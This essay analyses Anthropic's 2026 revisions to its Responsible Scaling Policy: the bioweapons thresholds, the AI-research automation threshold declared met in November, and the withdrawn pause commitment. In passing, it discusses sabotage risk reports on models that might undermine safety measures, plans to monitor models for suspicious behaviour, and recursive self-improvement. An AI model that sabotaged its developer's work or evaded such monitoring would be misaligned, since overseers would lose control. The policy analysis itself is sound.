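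Anthropic can better defend the 2026 revision as a return to something like its 2025 working definition of CBRN-4 than as a "clarification". That definition was raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team. This standard is also easier to test than "significant help", which is so broad that it could include the help a good textbook gives.

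Whether the new text is also a better guide to danger depends on what stops people from making novel weapons. Anthropic considers scarce human expertise the main barrier at present. Suppose a model made every stage of the work much faster but a team still needed one brilliant designer. If teams can't recruit such a person, the speed helps them little, and the new threshold rightly excludes it. But some teams may already have one. For them, faster work increases the danger, and the new wording doesn't count that increase, although the 2025 definition explicitly included "substantially accelerating existing processes" in state programmes.

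Later evidence from actual use makes that omission more worrying. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed it before release, saw "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Such attempts suggest that some of the people seeking help may already have experts, although they don't show that a model made much difference to anyone's programme.

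### What Anthropic concluded about CB-1 and CB-2

Under the old wording, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the change. In their system card, Anthropic again treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. Yet it also wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

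That sentence closely matches the old threshold's description of help, so anyone applying the earlier text would have had a strong argument that Mythos 5 met that part of it. But the old text also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and significant uplift does not by itself establish that. Anthropic also had not been quick to find CB-2 crossed while the old wording was in force. Its published conclusion about Mythos 5 applies only the new text, so the record does not show whether applying the old one would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by assessing the model against both versions and publishing both results.

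The company reached similar conclusions in its Risk Report of 14 August. According to Webull's summary, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, and stopped short of saying that its models could replace scarce expertise. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of the commentator's own objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

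Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, stresses how much that finding depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The reviewers know of no automated CB-2 test newer than one introduced with Opus 4.8 in May. The new threshold may be clearer than the old one, but testing models against it properly still means finding skilled people and watching them work, which is slow for a company that releases models every few months.

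A different decision on CB-2 might have changed less than the dispute suggests. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extending protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, and to sharing recommendations on the most worrying threats with policymakers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 anyway. The essay proposes formal warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles, so that decisions in such unclear cases would also follow a written rule.

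The larger difference would have been in what Anthropic had to tell the public. Its recommendations for the whole industry call for much stronger security once a model crosses CB-2, at roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own, but its Risk Reports must address, where relevant, whether it does. As long as it judges that its models fall short of CB-2, it can avoid saying publicly that it has built a model that needs stronger security under its own recommendations.

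## Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research

In 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI that automates AI research in two. It rewrote the threshold three times in 2026, compared with once for its novel weapons threshold. In November 2026, it disclosed that it had met the latest version of the AI research threshold.

This threshold addresses the danger of a feedback loop in which an AI system that does useful AI research helps build a better system, which then does more of the research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without human involvement. When Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, it warned that such abilities could produce advances faster than it could evaluate them.

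Unlike a biological threshold, which concerns what one model can help a person do, the research threshold has come to depend on how fast a whole company is improving its models. That pace also depends on the company's staff, chips and some luck, and no test of a single model can measure it directly. This is part of why Anthropic has rewritten the threshold.

### The entry-level researcher

In March 2025, Anthropic divided the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper one was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic called this a minor clarification, which seems fair, because a model might do a junior researcher's job long before it changed the pace of the field. Once a model reached the lower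 level, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic could no longer rely on its tests to rule out that a model had crossed the lower level, so it relied partly on judgement, including a survey of employees who used the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, which mattered because the survey was small. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer response options and other evidence that would show acceleration earlier.

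METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It changed its mind because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had also given METR a non-public document containing the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence.

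Employees are worth asking because they know the work better than any benchmark designer does. But they work for the company whose rule is at stake, and when they say whether a model could replace a junior colleague, they may be guessing about tools and supervision that nobody has tried yet. A survey like this can support a finding, but it is weak as the main reason for concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold.

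When Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, it activated the stronger safeguards. It admitted to growing doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold, but still determined that the model had not.

Anthropic did not rely on that determination alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a model might undermine the company's work or safety measures on its own initiative. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It covered much the same subject as the case that crossing the threshold would have required, so the company did most of what a crossing would have entailed without conceding that one had occurred. This was a sensible response to a doubtful result, and more useful than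 further debate over the survey. But a company can drop a voluntary measure more easily than one its policy requires.

### From junior researchers to the pace of progress

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the entry-level threshold with one for systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

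Anthropic gave sabotage a separate entry, covering systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly cause a later catastrophe. This was a reasonable correction, because the danger of sabotage depends more on a model's access and ability to deceive than on whether it could do a junior employee's job. Anthropic promises to report on such systems in its Risk Reports. The stronger requirement, a convincing argument that they will not carry out sabotage, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

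The new threshold was looser as a rule about automating research. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work would have crossed the old lower level but might be far from the new one. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic had just written that it was struggling to rule out the old level. But Anthropic was rewriting the entire policy for reasons that went well beyond this threshold, so the dates alone don't prove that the Opus 4.6 result prompted the change.

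Anthropic then revised the new test in April and again in July.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | The same |
| Compared with | Progress in 2018–2024 | The rate it would expect without significant AI contributions | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has observed without them |
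| Role of automation | The model makes the faster progress possible | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | The same |
| Outlook | Not specified | The trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

### Progress and productivity

After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out that its test could refer to AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the people improving them. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement.

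A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses numbers to show how much the two can differ. In a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 9 times. Two such years would produce a scale-up of 81 times, and a company would have to achieve roughly that in one year to double the rate of progress.

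Now suppose that AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, and that algorithmic progress doubles as a result. Algorithmic efficiency then triples twice during the year instead of once, a ninefold gain. Computing power still triples once, because more productive researchers don't speed up data centre construction. Since the gains multiply, the simplest way to compare the years is to count triplings.

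| | Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Effective scale-up | Triplings | Pace against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 2 | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 3× | 9× | 27× | 3 | 1.5 |
| Progress doubled | 3× | 27× | 81× | 4 | 2 |

The company in the second row has crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but is only halfway there on the progress reading, which requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Even the second row's estimate of progress is generous, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait for the same chips to run their experiments, in which case algorithmic progress would speed up by less than a factor of two.

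In practice, the gap has been much larger. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported about a sixfold gain with Claude Mythos 5. Meanwhile, benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if staff greatly overstated the sixfold gain, the true gain could still be more than twofold. If the threshold refers to productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it months before it said so.

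Anthropic's choice between the readings was fair. The February text referred to "AI progress", and staff feeling faster would not normally count as doubling progress. Anthropic also published the clarification seven months before METR's figures appeared.

Other parts of the April revision did change the rule. Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of its two main updates significantly changed the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because the revision changed what progress is compared with. Version 3.0 used a fixed historical period, which outsiders can at least try to measure. Version 3.1 used the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That rate is hypothetical, and Anthropic estimates it even though the rule is meant to restrain Anthropic.

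Two additions made the threshold easier to trigger. Anthropic would now also treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The phrase "observe or expect", which became important in November, also let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before the faster progress showed up in its results.

### The July amendment

Anthropic's updated threshold took effect on 8 July 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic decided that AI making progress much faster than it would otherwise be should not count as crossing the threshold if the overall rate of progress stays constant or falls. The August 2026 Risk Report includes the update among the changes made since the previous report, under the heading "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D".

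Suppose a company scores its models on a scale of general ability. In its best years before AI contributed much, the score rose by 10 points a year. The easy improvements have since run out, and without AI the score would now rise by only 5 points a year. With AI, it still rises by 10. That is double the rate expected without AI, so the company would meet the main test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the company's earlier best rate, or 20 points a year, so the company would fall far short of that threshold.

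Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway process, and that a constant rate of improvement is some evidence that no such process has begun. If improvements get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, the trend may continue unchanged. Anthropic could also argue that the old text already excluded this case, because it required a trend that could lead to further acceleration.

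But in the example, AI is responsible for half of the company's progress, and its staff may already understand much less about how its models are developed. The slowdown in other sources of progress might also be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, the pace could jump as soon as the shortage ended. The company would then have to build its monitoring and security in a hurry, even though a threshold is meant to get that work started early.

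The July amendment loosened the rule on any reading. Anything that meets its main test also meets April's, but the example shows that a case can meet April's test and fail July's. Replacing "could lead" with "seems likely to lead" makes the threshold even harder to meet. Anthropic did call this a revision, and it explained the change in more detail than the novel-weapons change six weeks earlier. The explanation cited further discussion but no evaluation result.

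It was also very close to the threshold at the time. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

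Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. When a result is that close, the outcome depends on how the policy treats uncertainty. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to act as though it had crossed the threshold, whereas under version 3.4 Anthropic has met the threshold if it determines that it has.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

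In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. By August, 26% of the measured work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

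The index doesn't show whether Anthropic had met its threshold. A company could have AI do a quarter of its research and still speed up very little if the other three-quarters limited its overall pace. The figures would have mattered more under the old entry-level test. A model might still have fallen short of that test because no area was fully automated, but Anthropic would have found it very hard to show that its models were well below it.

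Measures of general ability have a different weakness. They would understate how much a model speeds up the development of the next one if the model was built for research without many added general skills. thezvi guesses that this is true of Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, noting that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress, although Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for internal use.

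Estimates rose through the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That was short of a finding that progress had doubled, though "at least" left the possibility open. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its estimate of 1.9 for benchmark progress since October 2025 had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader best guess was a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, as summarised by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

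Even if all these estimates are right, they don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the new pace is only about 1.7 times that. Since July, the rule has required progress to double relative to both the historical pace and the pace expected without AI, so this example would meet only the first requirement. On the other hand, automation need only account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may account for the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

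Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one for withholding the estimate of what progress would have been without AI, because the threshold can't be applied without that estimate.

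### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated the research threshold, part of its RSP, just before its stock market flotation. The determination appears in Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator.

Zinner traced the wording through three versions. In the prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

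Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluding, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The determination and the system card are consistent because, since April, the rule has covered a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. The February wording was about what "a model could" do, so under it Anthropic would have found it harder to declare the threshold crossed on this evidence.

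Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them will apply its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. The filing doesn't specify which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of redactions.

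The determination did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.4, once this threshold is reached, the company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug bounty hunters do. It must publish Risk Reports on all this, with external review. Its remaining promises of delay apply to "highly capable" models, which this threshold also defines, but those promises depend on what competitors are doing.

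Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the internal testing goal on 6 October, five weeks before the determination. But the company had become sceptical that isolated networks were a feasible security measure within the next one to two years (Anthropic, 2026). In the November filing, it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

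Based on a forecast, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. It could have waited and argued that its newest model hadn't crossed it, as a company under pressure to avoid a burdensome rule would be expected to do. The declaration counts in Anthropic's favour, though less than it would have if crossing the threshold had required a halt. Anthropic also had legal reasons to be candid, since a company selling shares can get into trouble for hiding a known risk.

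Critics suspected a commercial motive. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and calling for limits on its political influence. According to Techkoll, the signatories include the author Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was their competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, but if it is right, declaring the threshold met may have helped Anthropic sell its shares.

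Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the broader charge on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to do it safely, and he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He described building a successor with no human involvement as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). His essay doesn't address Tegmark's claim about what investors heard. It also leaves Anthropic a lot of room to keep automating its research, as it intends to, without reaching full automation.

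Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He described the delay as proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new, more advanced model to help develop later ones, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay and the 14-day wait are not among the measures that version 3.4 attaches to the research threshold, although both slow the process that the threshold was written to detect.

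## Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause, and the argument over binding rules

When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, no written rule required it to. Until February of that year, its RSP had committed it to pause whenever a model needed safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, announced and effective on 24 February 2026. This went further than rewording a threshold, which would have changed only when the commitment applied. People still disagree about whether a company should be able to withdraw a promise that was meant to restrain it.

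### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards for a capability threshold ready in time.

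Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception for the behaviour of other developers. GovAI records that Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and later widened it.

| | If safeguards were not ready | How competitors could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
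| Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pause | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals lagged. It now starts from the safeguards it expects to manage alone and recommends the stronger ones to the whole industry.

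Suppose Anthropic builds a model that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal, and it cannot yet prevent the theft. Under version 2.2, it had to hold the model back or invoke the exception, in which case it also promised to press the US government for regulation. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead with its existing security and describe the gap in its next Risk Report. If every rival is careless, Anthropic may release the model under either version, but only version 2.2 required it to invoke an exception to do so.

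Some conditions remain. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. But GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

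### Which of the reasons came from evaluations

Only one of Anthropic's reasons was an evaluation result, and it concerned the tests more than how dangerous the models were. The company had found that models approached its thresholds without clearly passing them because, it said, the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Under the old policy, that kind of doubt led to stronger safeguards, so it can't by itself explain why the company dropped the pause.

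A second set of reasons concerned the policy's mixed record in practice. The RSP had pushed Anthropic to develop classifiers that block dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same principles. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but this did not happen. This record is evidence about the policy, although it comes from Anthropic's assessment of itself. It doesn't show what a pause would achieve, since Anthropic reported no case in which it had paused under the policy.

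The remaining reasons were rivals, politics and the difficulty of securing the most capable models. Anthropic emphasized rivals most in the policy's text. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The main argument for version 3.0 was therefore a forecast of what competitors would do, which no test of a model could confirm or refute.

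On security, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, which judged the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" to achieve. This was evidence that the hardest requirements were out of reach, but it was not new. RAND had published the judgement in 2024, and Anthropic then issued three more versions of the RSP with the pause commitment intact. RAND's highest level is also one step above the level Anthropic recommends for its research and novel-weapons thresholds.

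Anthropic deserves some credit for the way it loosened the policy. It had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels, so it could have defined them to make compliance easy and nominally kept the pause commitment. Few outsiders would have noticed until much later. Anthropic considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### The case for goals a company can revise

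Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends revisable goals, arguing that nobody can write good rigid commitments for a technology that changes this fast. He wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that a looser rule is a broken promise. A company that binds itself to a mistaken rule may assign its best people to satisfy the rule's exact wording and delay more useful work.

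He also thinks an ambitious target motivates people only if they can reach it. Anthropic's experience with the biological weapons safeguards supports this, because staff across the company had to cooperate to build working classifiers, and they succeeded. The safeguards for the next level up were so demanding and vague that nobody had a clear task.

The strongest part of the argument is that if declaring a threshold crossed would stop the company's main business, everyone who assesses the evidence has a reason to find that the model falls short. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met at a time when doing so did not require a halt, which fits the argument's prediction. It also fits a less flattering reading, in which the company could be candid because the declaration had so few consequences.

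Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. In February 2026, it had "moderate confidence" that it would match its bug bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it met this goal almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

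This is decent evidence that a goal without a penalty can get hard work done. But this goal helped the company protect its products and did not require it to hold any back. Another goal, which Anthropic reported completing in April, was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. A company can meet a goal like that by starting the work, whatever the results. The pause commitment covered cases where a model was ready but the work had not succeeded.

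### People who relied on the promise

Critics of version 3.0 object that people had acted on the promise. Some took jobs at Anthropic, or defended the company to sceptics, because they believed it would stop if it could not make a model safe. The central question for these critics is whether Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the promise after benefiting from it, which is not automatically settled even if the new policy is better.

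Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among reasons to doubt the company, saying version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied with his own list, which included heavily filtering biological requests, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. A record of such decisions is a reason to trust Anthropic's character, but it doesn't replace a specific promise, which is meant to spare outsiders from having to judge character.

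Amodei has explained that a reputation for caution is valuable because it helps Anthropic recruit. He writes that many of the thousands of people it has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. Some of them presumably had the pause commitment in mind. Eleven other companies have published similar frameworks, and GovAI worries that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding any new transparency.

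Anthropic can argue that it gave fair notice, because it had always called the RSP a living document and disclosed the exception for competitors in a footnote. But the promise itself was at the front of the document, and GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The footnote also covered only the case in which a less careful rival caught up. Even someone who had read every word could not have predicted that Anthropic would remove the general promise before that happened.

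Anthropic could have changed a bad rule and still been fair to these people by announcing the change some months ahead. Employees could then have objected or left, and other companies could have responded, before the new text took effect.

### Uncertainty as a reason to stop

Other critics think Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion from its ambiguous tests. They argue that a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous should wait until it can. In their view, a pause commitment is meant for cases where tests are inconclusive, because a company with conclusive tests would know what to do without one.

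The usual reply is that the tests may stay inconclusive for years, so such a rule could amount to a permanent ban. It would also stop only the company that follows it. If four developers are about to release models of similar ability and one of them waits, the public still faces the other three models, and the cautious company may lose the money and influence it uses for safety research.

But this reply shifts the justification from the tests to competitors. If a developer had the same ambiguous results but no rivals, hardly anyone would say that it should carry on because its tests were inconclusive. If that is right, the ambiguity did little to justify version 3.0, and the case for the decision depends on Anthropic's forecast about its rivals.

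A developer also has options between stopping altogether and carrying on as before, such as keeping a model inside the company or releasing it to a few vetted customers while it gathers better evidence. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments with only modest drawbacks, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve any release above a certain level of ability.

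Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they value the Risk Reports, which also cover models used only inside the company, and they note that none of the existing safeguards became weaker. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, because it is "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed".

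That is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, and Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely. But it is an awkward defence for Anthropic, because if the company would not have kept the promise, employees and lawmakers relied for more than two years on something that wasn't true.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A promise can fail in this way without anyone having lied. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best choice, and the government pays. Builders expect this, so they build. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best after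 others have acted, even though the government has learned nothing new and its aims have not changed.

An AI developer can face the same problem. Suppose that in the first year it promises to pause if a model is ever ready before its safeguards are. If people believe the promise, the developer gains 10 units of value, because good researchers join and cautious customers sign contracts. There is a one-in-four chance that the condition is met in the second year. The developer would then lose 30 units by pausing, or 12 units in lost trust by breaking the promise.

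| | Gain in year one | Cost in year two if safeguards are late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the promise and keeps it | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Makes the promise, is believed, and breaks it | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Makes the promise and nobody believes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, the developer is 2.5 units better off making the promise and keeping it than making none. But if the safeguards turn out to be late, it has already received the 10 units and would now lose 30 by keeping the promise and only 12 by breaking it, so it breaks it. Anyone who can do this arithmetic will expect that and won't believe the promise, which leaves the developer with nothing. It would be better off if it could bind itself to keep the promise.

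The developer has another option if it can amend its policy whenever it likes. A revision with a board vote and a thoughtful explanation looks much better than a broken promise, so it might reduce trust by only 4. Amending then becomes even more attractive than breaking the rule, and outsiders have even less reason to believe the promise. If amending had no downside, people could learn from the policy only what the developer intends today. Anthropic was never quite in that position, since a change needed the board's approval and was sure to attract criticism. The commitment had some force, but only because of these obstacles.

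Much of this fits what happened. The promise helped Anthropic's recruiting and reputation early on, and Anthropic withdrew it "before we reach these higher levels", where keeping it would have been a burden. But unlike Kydland and Prescott's government, Anthropic had learned something. Suppose the developer in the example discovers that the chance of late safeguards was always one in two. Keeping the promise would then have an expected value of −5, and the developer should never have made it. Anthropic makes roughly this defence. It had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them, and says they have moved slowly.

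One way to tell whether a company is revising a promise because it learned something or because it is tempted to escape it is to ask whether it foresaw the problem when it made the promise. Anthropic had foreseen careless rivals, since it wrote an exception for them into the first version of its policy. It also says it recognised then that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It says it misjudged how ambiguous its thresholds would prove and how much governments would do. Those are real discoveries, but Anthropic learned less than its full list of reasons suggests.

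Kydland and Prescott's argument also exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's standard of judging every revision on its merits. The government in their example does the same when it protects the houses. Each decision may be right at the time, but regularly deciding this way makes every future promise less believable. Karnofsky could fairly answer that the government in the example knows exactly what a good rule looks like but AI companies do not, and a badly chosen rule can do more harm than a loss of credibility.

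### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

An intermediate view holds that companies will write bad rules but can't be trusted to relax them alone. A company could tighten a rule as soon as evidence supported doing so, but could loosen one only through a slower procedure controlled by someone outside the company. For example, it would add safeguards the same day a test showed that a model gave more help with weapons than expected. If a test suggested that the safeguards were excessive, the company would publish its case and an independent body would examine the evidence. The looser rule would take effect months later, and only for models whose training began after the announcement.

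Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested that new economic policy rules might take effect only after a two-year delay, so that governments could not rewrite them to suit the moment. In the example above, suppose the missing safeguards need another six months of work and an amendment takes nine months to come into force. The developer gains nothing by amending the rule, because it could release the model sooner by finishing the safeguards, but it can still correct a rule that is wrong for the long run.

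The procedure also needs a way to tell whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, since companies often call their changes clarifications. One workable test is to count a change as a loosening if any model that would have failed under the old text could pass under the new one. By that test, both the novel-weapons revision of May 2026 and the research threshold amendment of July would have needed the slow route, even though the May revision was stricter in one respect.

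A company may hesitate to adopt a strict rule that such a procedure makes hard to undo, and would keep its new safeguards informal instead. To avoid this, it could announce at the start that some stricter rules are trials that expire after a fixed period unless it renews them. A slow procedure can also prolong a rule that hinders safety work. Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, and a slow procedure would have delayed that change. The independent body would need the power to approve such changes quickly.

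Finding that body is probably the hardest part. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations yet exist to carry out broad external review. Williams and Freund reply that a company would help create such organisations by promising to work with them.

### The Trust's new powers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might do part of this job. On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of the RSP gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also formally required regular briefings of the Trust. The powers Anthropic lists don't include blocking a release or vetoing a change to the policy, so Anthropic can still loosen a rule without the Trust's consent.

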